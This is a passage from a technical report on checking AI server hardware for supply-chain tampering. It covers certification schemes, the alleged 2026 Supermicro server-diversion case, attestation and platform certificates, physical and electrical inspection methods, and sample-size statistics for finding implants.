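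To guard against careless auditors, TIA's *SCS 9001 Certification Code of Practice* (2026) requires a lead auditor from outside the team to review each audit and an accreditation body to watch every certification company at work once a year. However, the scheme's current version is barely in operation. In early December 2026, certification companies were still going through accreditation for it, and TIA had not yet listed any.

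According to TIA's *Overview of SCS 9001 Certification* (2026), a company's record becomes public only after it passes. An assessor therefore can't learn from the public record that an ODM tried and failed. TIA also refuses companies that the US government has listed as untrustworthy, which could exclude some Chinese parts makers.

US Customs and Border Protection runs the fourth scheme, the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT). Members agree to protect cargo against smuggling and terrorism, and in return face fewer customs inspections. Customs specialists visit to check seals, fences, gates, staff screening and the loading of trucks. Foreign manufacturers can join only if they are in Mexico or Canada, so the plant in Ciudad Juárez could be a member but the one in Tainan could not. A visit could reveal weaknesses at the loading dock, but the specialists don't compare circuit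 boards with their designs.

| | Common Criteria | O-TTPS (ISO/IEC 20243) | SCS 9001 | C-TPAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What auditors examine | Site security and control of design and production files for a product | Documents on design, sourcing and supply-chain processes | Supply-chain security management | Cargo, site and staff security |
| Auditor | Licensed laboratory, sometimes with a government certifier | Recognized assessor, or the company itself | Accredited certification company | US customs specialists |
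| Notice | Agreed program; at least a month for the French certifier | The company starts the process and submits files | Dates agreed in advance | Usually about 30 days |
| Frequency | Per evaluation; in France, results reusable for one year, sometimes two | Every three years | Yearly, with a fuller audit every three years | At least every four years |
| Meaning of the certificate | The site met the requirements for a stated assurance level | The company's processes conform, for the products or units it named | The management system conforms | The company is a member in good standing |
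| AI server factory publicly listed | None known | None named | None known | No public member list |

These schemes can make tampering harder, because good access control gives an insider fewer chances. But an auditor could follow any of the four correctly without comparing a finished board with its approved design. If an ODM has been through a Common Criteria visit, the assessor should ask for the visit report as well as the certificate. ANSSI requires evaluators to record what they verified for each item and why they found it satisfactory.

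### The Supermicro indictment of March 2026

On March 19, 2026, US prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people linked to Supermicro: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a contractor. The company is not a defendant, and the indictment names neither it nor its chief executive, according to Fortune (2026).

In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that three men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many of these allegedly went on to China without the required US licenses, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

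The manufacturer's own compliance staff audited the buyer's stock in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had sent the real servers to China and filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas during the scheme. Some replicas from the August audit were allegedly reused for a US Commerce Department inspection. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates this inspection to December 2025 and describes it as a post-shipment verification, a check that exported goods are where they should be. Before the inspectors came, Sun and a broker allegedly put labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas and their boxes. Prosecutors don't say in their press release whether the replicas convinced either group of inspectors.

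Sun pleaded guilty on October 8 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne (2026), *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Supermicro has ended its contract with him and cut ties with Liaw and Chang. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena (Patel (2026), *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun's plea does not prove the claims about Liaw and Chang, which all remain allegations.

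If the account is right, an inspector could have counted every box, read every serial number and found that they all matched the invoices. That would have established how many labeled objects were in the building, but to confirm that they were the servers on the invoices, the inspector would have had to open some, switch them on and authenticate them.

An assessor looking for tampering has a harder task than those inspectors, who had to tell working servers from empty replicas. A server with an implant runs normally, has the right serial number and contains genuine accelerators.

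### Making a visit harder to stage

Short notice limits how much a host can prepare. Thousands of replicas take time to make and move, so a visit at 24 hours' notice would have been more likely to expose the alleged scheme than one the buyer could plan for. Short notice is less effective against a single technician, who can hide a few parts in minutes.

Random selection also helps only if nobody can swap the chosen units. Once the assessor has picked ten trays, someone from the assessor's team should stay with them. If the host offers to bring the trays to a meeting room later, the host has time to replace them.

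For the power-on test, each chosen tray should produce an attestation report in reply to a fresh random number from the assessor, so that nobody can reuse an old report. A non-working replica would fail at once. But a liquid-cooled tray needs the right power supply and cooling, which most warehouses lack, so the assessor may have to accompany the trays to the integration plant's test station.

Surveillance footage can show an assessor what happened before a visit. According to the US prosecutors, surveillance cameras recorded the preparation of the replicas before the Commerce Department's inspection. An inspector who had asked for the previous two days' footage might have seen this. Footage is more trustworthy if a security company or landlord stores it than if the host does, and the assessor should choose which hours to watch.

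Finally, the assessor can compare what they see on site with records that the host doesn't control. In the Keelung case, prosecutors say the data center lacked the power and bandwidth for 130 servers. An inspector could have asked the electricity supplier how much power it could deliver to the site and compared that with what the servers needed. At a factory, the assessor can check the number of boards on the floor against the bare-board maker's delivery notes, or the trucks seen at the dock against the carrier's bookings.

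### Why manufacturers want notice

Manufacturers have good reasons to prefer announced visits. A board plant has soldering ovens, forklifts and high-voltage test equipment that could hurt an untrained visitor. The visitor could also damage chips with static electricity, and nobody might notice until the server fails months later.

Other customers' products are a larger problem for unannounced visits. An assessor who arrives without warning may see an unreleased server that belongs to a rival of the hyperscaler, which could put the ODM in breach of contract. With notice, staff can cover the boards or schedule the rival's work for another day.

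Visits also reduce output. If the line makes 500 boards in a 20-hour day, stopping it for two hours means 50 fewer boards, enough for 12 trays. If no one at the plant is hiding anything, advance notice can also improve the visit, because the right engineers will be there.

The two sides can address most of these concerns without revealing the exact day well in advance. The assessor's staff could complete the safety training months ahead, and other customers could approve the assessor's firm before the visit. The ODM would know the quarter of the visit and get 24 hours' notice of the date. The assessor would watch the line without stopping it, and the hyperscaler would pay for any boards the assessor took away.

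The ODM could still close off one line to protect a rival's product. If it does, it should have to give the reason in writing and let the assessor in later. The assessor's report should list the area as unseen.

### Changes that a visitor cannot see

An assessor who visits for three days of an 80-day production run sees less than 4% of it. An engineer could load a different program into the placement machine the following week. The assessor can copy the hashes of the machine programs during the visit and ask for them again when the order is finished, but the ODM would supply the second set.

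An assessor who watches the production line all day could still miss a change to the design files, because every board would match the factory's own parts list.

Tampering at a sub-tier supplier happens before the parts reach the factory being inspected. The Chinese power converters arrive in Tainan as finished units, and an assessor watching a machine place one on a board can't see the chips inside it. The assessor could also visit the converter factory, if its owner and Chinese law allowed it, but that factory buys its chips from another supplier.

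## Testing delivered servers when the factory stays closed

The assessor can look inside the Chinese power converters without entering the factory that made them, because finished converters are in the trays in Texas. If the hyperscaler agrees, the assessor can also copy the trays' firmware, X-ray their boards and take a few trays apart, and none of these tests requires permission from anyone abroad.

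Assessors have difficulty knowing what an untampered tray looks like. Nearly every test compares the delivered machine with a reference, such as a parts list, a published hash or another board, and the suspected factory may have supplied the reference too. The slower tests also take too long to run on all 10,000 trays.

### Platform certificates

A platform certificate is a signed list of a machine's components that the manufacturer issues and the buyer can compare with the delivered machine. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, defines the format and released the current version, 2.1, in January 2026.

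*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) describes a NIST project that tried out these certificates on laptops and on servers from Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Intel. At the factory, the manufacturer runs a program that lists the finished machine's parts. The program adds the identity of a security chip in the machine, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which holds a secret key designed never to leave the chip. The manufacturer then signs the list. A certificate copied to a different server will fail the check because that server has a different security chip.

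The buyer's side of the procedure has four steps:

1. Get the certificate. Intel's customers download it from a website using the serial number, while Dell and HPE servers store it inside the machine.
2. Check that the signature traces back to the manufacturer. Dell's tool also sends the server a challenge that only the holder of the matching secret key can answer.
3. Scan the machine for its parts and compare the result with the signed list. Dell's tool reports any swapped or missing part that the certificate covers.
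4. Enter the machine in the buyer's inventory. If a technician later replaces a part, the owner or manufacturer signs an updated record.

In the hypothetical order, the ODM would sign each tray's certificate in Ciudad Juárez, after assembly. A check in Texas could reveal that someone had swapped a network card in the border warehouse. It would not show whether anyone had tampered with the boards in Tainan or on the flight to Mexico, because the ODM would have listed the parts as they were when it signed.

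The scan also finds only parts that identify themselves electronically. Intel's tool reads the motherboard, processor, memory modules, drives, power supplies and network devices, among others. The rice-sized component on the suspect tray would probably not identify itself, so the scan would still match the certificate. Altered firmware could also return the expected answers to the scanning program. Some parts are harder to imitate, such as the Seagate drives in NIST's project, which had their own keys and signed a reply to a challenge.

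Diamond and colleagues tested the checks mainly with mismatched data. They gave Intel's tool another machine's parts file, then another machine's certificate, and it rejected both. In a test of a different tool, they changed a virtual machine's hardware, and the system detected the change. They say this was not a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker, and they report no attempt to build a tampered server that would pass the checks.

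The US National Security Agency's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) recommends checking every machine on delivery, or a random selection until the checks are automated. It advises buyers to treat machines that fail as defective and return them. An assessor looking for tampering should keep the failed machines, because returning them would give the best evidence to a company under suspicion.

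The buyer has to ask for certificates before production. In 2023, the NSA wrote that most computer makers offered them, some only as an option. Nvidia's *Appendix B* lists a TPM among the requirements for a GB300-generation compute tray, so a certificate would have a TPM to refer to, but that doesn't mean the ODM issued a certificate. If the 10,000 trays arrived without certificates, the hyperscaler can still create its own. The Trusted Computing Group allows anyone to issue a certificate and leaves the person checking it to decide whether to trust the issuer. A certificate created in Texas would help detect swaps made after it was created, but not earlier ones.

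### Attestation

Attestation is more useful for detecting altered firmware. The device's root of trust calculates a hash of the stored firmware and signs the hash with a key that only it holds. The assessor checks the signature and compares the hash with the manufacturer's reference value.

Nvidia describes how this works on its GB200 switch tray, which connects the accelerators in a rack. Separate roots of trust report on the firmware of the BMC, the main processor, a programmable chip and the switch chips. Each root of trust covers its own firmware and both flash memories that hold its component's firmware. A TPM covers the software that starts the switch's operating system. A compute tray contains different parts, so the assessor needs the equivalent list for that tray. According to an answer on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*,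 the compute tray's accelerators can sign reports on their own firmware, but those reports don't cover the host computer's driver software.

As in a power-on test during a site visit, the assessor should send a fresh random number with every request. One of the switch tray's interfaces makes this number optional and has the BMC generate it if the user doesn't, so an assessor who suspects the BMC should always supply the number. On that tray the BMC can also collect the other chips' reports. It can't forge their signatures, but it could fail to pass on a report, so the assessor should find out why any report is missing.

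Attestation is easy to automate and leaves the trays intact, so the assessor can run it on all 10,000. Its main limit is the source of the reference values. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that, for its networking products, the company both vouches for the devices and supplies the reference values. A match shows that the firmware is what Nvidia released, so if an attacker had altered the code before its release, every tray would still match.

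| Tampering | Platform certificate | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Network card swapped in the border warehouse | Mismatch | Mismatch if the new card runs different firmware or can't prove its identity |
| BMC firmware altered on the truck | Probably no mismatch | Mismatch |
| Altered firmware signed with a stolen key | Probably no mismatch | Mismatch, if the reference values are genuine |
| Firmware altered before its official release | No mismatch | No mismatch |
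| Part swapped before the ODM signs the certificate | No mismatch | Mismatch only if the part has its own identity or firmware to check |
| Silent component soldered to a board | No mismatch | No mismatch, unless it changes the firmware that the root of trust reads |

A compromised factory can therefore certify an altered machine as correct. The assessor can reduce this risk by using reference data supplied by someone other than the factory. If the hyperscaler wrote the BMC's firmware, for example, it can recompile its source code and compare the result with the code on the trays. This works only if compiling the same source code always produces the same file.

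### Physical and electrical tests

A component that doesn't identify itself still takes up space and usually draws power. The assessor can look for it directly, starting with the methods that do the least damage.

The assessor photographs both sides of each board and compares the pictures with those of a reference unit presumed to be clean. This requires removing the cooling parts, which cover the chips that matter most. Software can line up the pictures and mark the differences, but a person has to decide which differences suggest tampering, because an ODM may have changed a capacitor supplier for ordinary reasons.

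The assessor next copies the firmware by connecting a reader directly to the flash chip. Copying it through the BMC is easier, but a compromised BMC could supply a clean copy. Some areas of the memory hold settings, logs and serial numbers that differ on every machine, so the assessor can't check them against a published hash. The assessor has to examine these areas separately because an attacker could hide code there.

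X-rays show what is under and inside the parts. A single image may be enough to find an extra chip in a power converter. Computed tomography (CT) combines many X-ray images into a three-dimensional picture that can show each layer of a circuit board separately. CT generally captures fine detail only in small objects, so a laboratory might scan only the area around the BMC, the connectors and the converters. The laboratory should copy the firmware before scanning, because a high dose of X-rays can alter data in flash memory.

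Electrical tests can cover a whole board at once. Every chip gets its power through a network of copper layers and capacitors. An instrument sends signals of many frequencies into this network and measures its impedance, or opposition to alternating current. An added or replaced part changes the impedance. *PDNPulse* (2022) and *Parasitic Circus* (2024) use the power network to detect altered boards. However, untampered boards also differ slightly in impedance, so a very small implant could go undetected.

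To find changes inside a chip, a laboratory has to remove its package, strip the silicon layer by layer and photograph each layer. The analysts then need the chip's design to compare with the photographs, and its maker may refuse to share it. Examining the unlisted component on the suspect tray this way could still be worthwhile without a design, because the circuits may show what the component does.

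Prices depend on the laboratory and the part, so the table gives time and equipment instead. The times for X-rays and delayering come from *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026), which gives a range of hours to weeks per device for such methods. The other times are rough estimates.

| Method | Finds | Misses | Time and equipment | Damage |
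|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual comparison | Added, missing or relabeled parts; fresh solder | Anything under a chip, inside a part or between board layers | An hour or two per tray; camera and microscope | None, if staff refit the cooling correctly |
| Firmware readout | Code that differs from the release | Code in memory the reader can't reach; changes made before release | Under an hour per chip; inexpensive reader | Usually none; unsoldering a chip can ruin the board |
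| X-ray and CT | Parts under chips, in connectors or inside converters | Changed circuits within a chip; details too fine for the machine | Hours to weeks; expensive machine and trained analyst | Usually none, apart from the risk to stored data |
| Impedance measurement | Parts or connections that affect the power network | Altered firmware; changes smaller than normal variation | Minutes per board once set up; laboratory analyzer | None |
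| Delayering | Altered circuits within a chip | Tampering elsewhere on the tray | Hours to weeks per chip; specialized laboratory | Destroys the chip |

### A study of power side-channel screening

Thummala and colleagues propose a test that would be quicker than X-rays and reveal more than checking whether a device works. It uses a side channel, which is information a device gives off unintentionally, in this case through its power consumption. A chip's power use varies with the code it runs, so altered firmware may be detectable from outside the chip. The US Department of Defense funded the work, which appeared in January 2026.

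They tested one Atmel XMEGA128D4, a simple microcontroller of the kind that might monitor a drone's battery and sensors. It sat on a board designed for power measurements and repeated a single task, encrypting short pieces of data. They recorded its power use 2,000 times with clean firmware and 2,000 times with firmware containing four malicious changes:

- A hidden routine that runs only if the input starts with a particular value.
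- A secret command that returns hidden data.
- A flipped bit in every encrypted output.
- A delay after the encryption.

They trained two neural networks on 1,600 of the clean recordings. One learned to imitate the recordings, and the other learned to tell the imitations from real ones. The second network then served as the detector and gave higher scores to recordings that looked unlike clean firmware. They used the remaining 400 clean recordings to set the alarm threshold.

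The detector flagged 93.2% of the recordings from the tampered firmware with its threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, and 97.1% with it set for 5%. Thummala and colleagues then tested each change separately, with 1,000 recordings of each. At the 1% threshold, the detector flagged all the recordings with the hidden routine, 99.8% of those with the delay and 52.6% of those with the flipped bit. It flagged none of those with the secret command, because nobody used that command during the recordings. The test therefore misses an attacker's code if the code stays inactive during testing.

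The 93.2% is a share of recordings from one chip, although Thummala and colleagues at one point describe it as a share of tampered devices. They reprogrammed the same chip for every version and made the main recordings in a single session. Clean chips also differ from one another, and the study doesn't show whether the detector could tell those differences from tampering. Thummala and colleagues acknowledge that the detector needs testing on more devices and in more sessions.

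Some of the results are also hard to interpret. The hidden routine should run for only one of 256 possible values of the first input byte, yet the detector flagged every recording. Perhaps the inputs always triggered the routine, or something else in the rebuilt firmware changed the power use. For the secret command, the paper reports a separation score of zero and calls this chance-level performance, but chance would give 0.5. Taken literally, zero means that every recording with the command looked more normal than every clean one, so something unrelated to the tampering may have influenced the scores. The flipped bit should be easy to find without measuring power, because it makes the encrypted output wrong.

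An AI server board is far more complicated than this setup. The GB300 compute tray in Nvidia's appendix has two main processors and four accelerators, which together draw thousands of watts, while the XMEGA is a single small chip with its own measuring point. Screening only the BMC would also be difficult, because a BMC runs a full operating system with many programs at once. The laboratory would have to isolate the BMC's power supply, make the BMC repeat a fixed task and collect new clean recordings after firmware updates. The experiment also included no hardware implants.

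If the method achieved the reported rates on whole trays, then in a batch of 10,000 with 20 tampered trays, it would flag about 19 of the tampered trays and 100 clean ones. About five out of six alarms would be false, but the assessor would have to X-ray only about 120 trays instead of 10,000.

### Finding a trustworthy reference unit

The first step of Thummala and colleagues' method is to record devices already known to be clean, although they say it doesn't require trusted reference hardware. The visual and X-ray comparisons also require devices known to be clean. When all 10,000 trays come from one ODM, the assessor can't assume that any of them is clean.

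Comparing the trays with each other is still a good start. If someone added a chip to 20 of them, each altered board will differ from most of the others. The comparison can't reveal a change to the design, because all the boards would share it.

The hyperscaler could get a reference tray by buying the same model anonymously through a reseller. An attacker who targeted one developer's order would probably not have altered other customers' trays. An older tray might also work if the ODM built it before the attacker could have known about the order. Neither is a safe reference if the attacker altered every tray of that model from the beginning.

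A tray built by another ODM to the same Nvidia design would be a more independent comparison, but it would differ in many legitimate ways, such as using other makers' capacitors, and the assessor would have to explain each difference. For bare boards, the hyperscaler could send the approved artwork to an unconnected board maker and order a few copies. These would help reveal a changed copper layer, but they would have no chips to compare.

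The approved design can replace the reference unit. *Parasitic Circus* calculates a board's expected impedance from its design files and compares it with measurements of the untrusted board. The assessor should use the chip designer's or hyperscaler's copy of the files, not the factory's. A board's design files don't describe the circuits inside chips that someone else supplied.

The most thorough option is to test one tray destructively. The laboratory photographs, X-rays and measures the tray while it is intact, then takes it apart and checks as much as possible against the approved design. If the tray contains an implant, the assessor has evidence of tampering. If it is clean, the earlier images and measurements become the reference for the other trays.

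Sealed samples from the production line would reduce this work if the hyperscaler had arranged for them. No reference is certain for a board with thousands of parts, but an attacker would find it hard to make the same change to a delivered tray, a unit bought anonymously and the hyperscaler's design files.

### How many trays to test

Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft calls for sample tests without giving a sample size, so the assessor has to choose one. Suppose k of N trays contain an implant, and the assessor inspects n trays at random. The test detects an implant in an inspected tray with probability s, the detection rate.

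The chance that the assessor inspects a particular tray is n/N, so the chance of finding the implant in a particular tampered tray is sn/N. The chance of missing it is 1 − sn/N. For the assessor to find nothing, this has to happen for all k tampered trays:

Chance of missing every implant ≈ (1 − sn/N)^k

The formula treats the tampered trays as independent, so it slightly overstates the chance of missing them all. The table shows how many of the 10,000 trays the assessor must inspect for a 95% chance of finding at least one implant.

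| Tampered trays (k) | Inspections needed with a perfect test | Inspections needed if the test finds 80% of implants |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 295 | About 370 |
| 20 | About 1,390 | About 1,740 |
| 10 | About 2,590 | About 3,240 |
| 1 | 9,500 | Impossible |

The last entry is impossible because, if there is just one implant, a test that finds 80% of implants has only an 80% chance of finding it, even if the assessor inspects every tray. Repeating the test helps only if its failures are random. A second photograph, for example, won't show an implant hidden under a chip.

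A laboratory that X-rayed five trays a day would need 59 days to inspect 295 trays, 518 days for 2,590, and more than five years for 9,500. A developer might accept a delay of 59 days, but few would wait longer than the hardware's useful life.

A random sample is therefore good at finding mass tampering. If a changed design puts an implant in every tray, inspecting one tray is enough to find it, provided the assessor has an independent reference. If the assessor inspects 295 trays and finds nothing, it is unlikely that 100 or more trays contain an implant that the test can recognize. But ten trays with implants could easily go undetected, because a sample of that size would miss all ten about 74% of the time.

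An attacker who knows this will tamper with as few trays as possible. If one altered BMC can spread an attack through the management network, one tray may be enough, and a random sample of 295 would have a 97% chance of missing it.

The assessor can improve these odds by adding trays chosen for a reason, such as repaired boards, trays with a gap in their chain of custody, and machines that will store model weights or signing keys. The assessor should also sample small batches separately. If a night shift built 50 trays with parts from a broker, a random sample of 295 from the whole order would include none of them about 22% of the time.

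The hyperscaler can also assign work to trays at random after delivery. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 trays will handle the most sensitive data, and an implant is useful only in one of those. An attacker who doesn't know which 50 will be chosen would have to alter about 138 trays to have an even chance of reaching one of them. A perfect test on 295 random trays would then have about a 98% chance of finding an implant. Random assignment doesn't help if an implant in any tray can reach the rest of the cluster.

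The detection rate is usually the least certain number in the calculation. The assessor can estimate it by hiding harmless test implants in 20 boards, mixing those boards with clean ones and sending them all to the laboratory without saying which have implants. If the laboratory finds 16 of the 20, the estimate is 80%, but with so few boards the true rate could plausibly be below 60% or above 90%. The estimate also applies only to implants like those in the trial.

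Based on these numbers, a reasonable plan is to run the cheap tests on every tray and the expensive ones on a sample. For the hypothetical order, the assessor could run attestation on all 10,000 trays, X-ray about 300 random trays and every tray that looks suspicious, and take one or two apart completely. If any test finds an implant, the assessor should next inspect every tray from the same batch.

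### The 2018 examination of Supermicro boards

A well-known sample test followed an October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek article alleging that Chinese agents had put spy chips on motherboards made for Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the story. *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report* (Fleishman, 2018) noted that no other news outlet or security researcher had confirmed it. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a sequel in 2021. *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions* (Hackett, 2021) described the original investigation as "widely disputed".

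Supermicro hired an outside firm to examine its boards. Supermicro (2018) told customers in a letter of December 11 that the firm had tested a "representative sample" and found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware". The sample included the type of board shown in the article, boards bought by companies the article named, and newer boards.

Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, reported for Reuters that a person familiar with the work identified the firm as Nardello & Co., an investigations company. The person said Nardello tested boards in current production and versions sold to Apple and Amazon, examined software and design files, and found no unauthorized components and no signals being sent out.

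Supermicro didn't publish the report or name the firm, though customers could reportedly ask for details. In its letter, Supermicro mentioned a "thorough examination and a range of functional tests" but didn't say how many boards the firm examined, who chose them, whether anyone used X-rays or what the boards were compared with.

If the examination was competent, it is good evidence against an implant on every board of the tested models. Testing even a few boards could rule that out, and checking the design files strengthened the evidence. The examination is much weaker evidence against tampering with a few selected boards. If Nardello had tested 30 random boards of one model with a perfect method and found nothing, it would be unlikely that more than about 10% of that model's boards had implants. But an attacker interested in two or three customers would need to tamper with far fewer.

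The source of the boards also matters. "Versions" sold to Apple and Amazon could mean boards taken from those companies' data centers or boards of the same models from Supermicro's own stock. If someone had altered only the boards shipped to Apple, testing stock of the same model would not have found the implants.

None of this supports Bloomberg's allegation, and one would expect a clean result if the story was wrong. But a customer who read only the letter couldn't calculate how much tampering the test might have missed. An assessor reporting on the 10,000 trays should state how many they inspected, who chose them, where the reference came from, and how many test implants the laboratory found.
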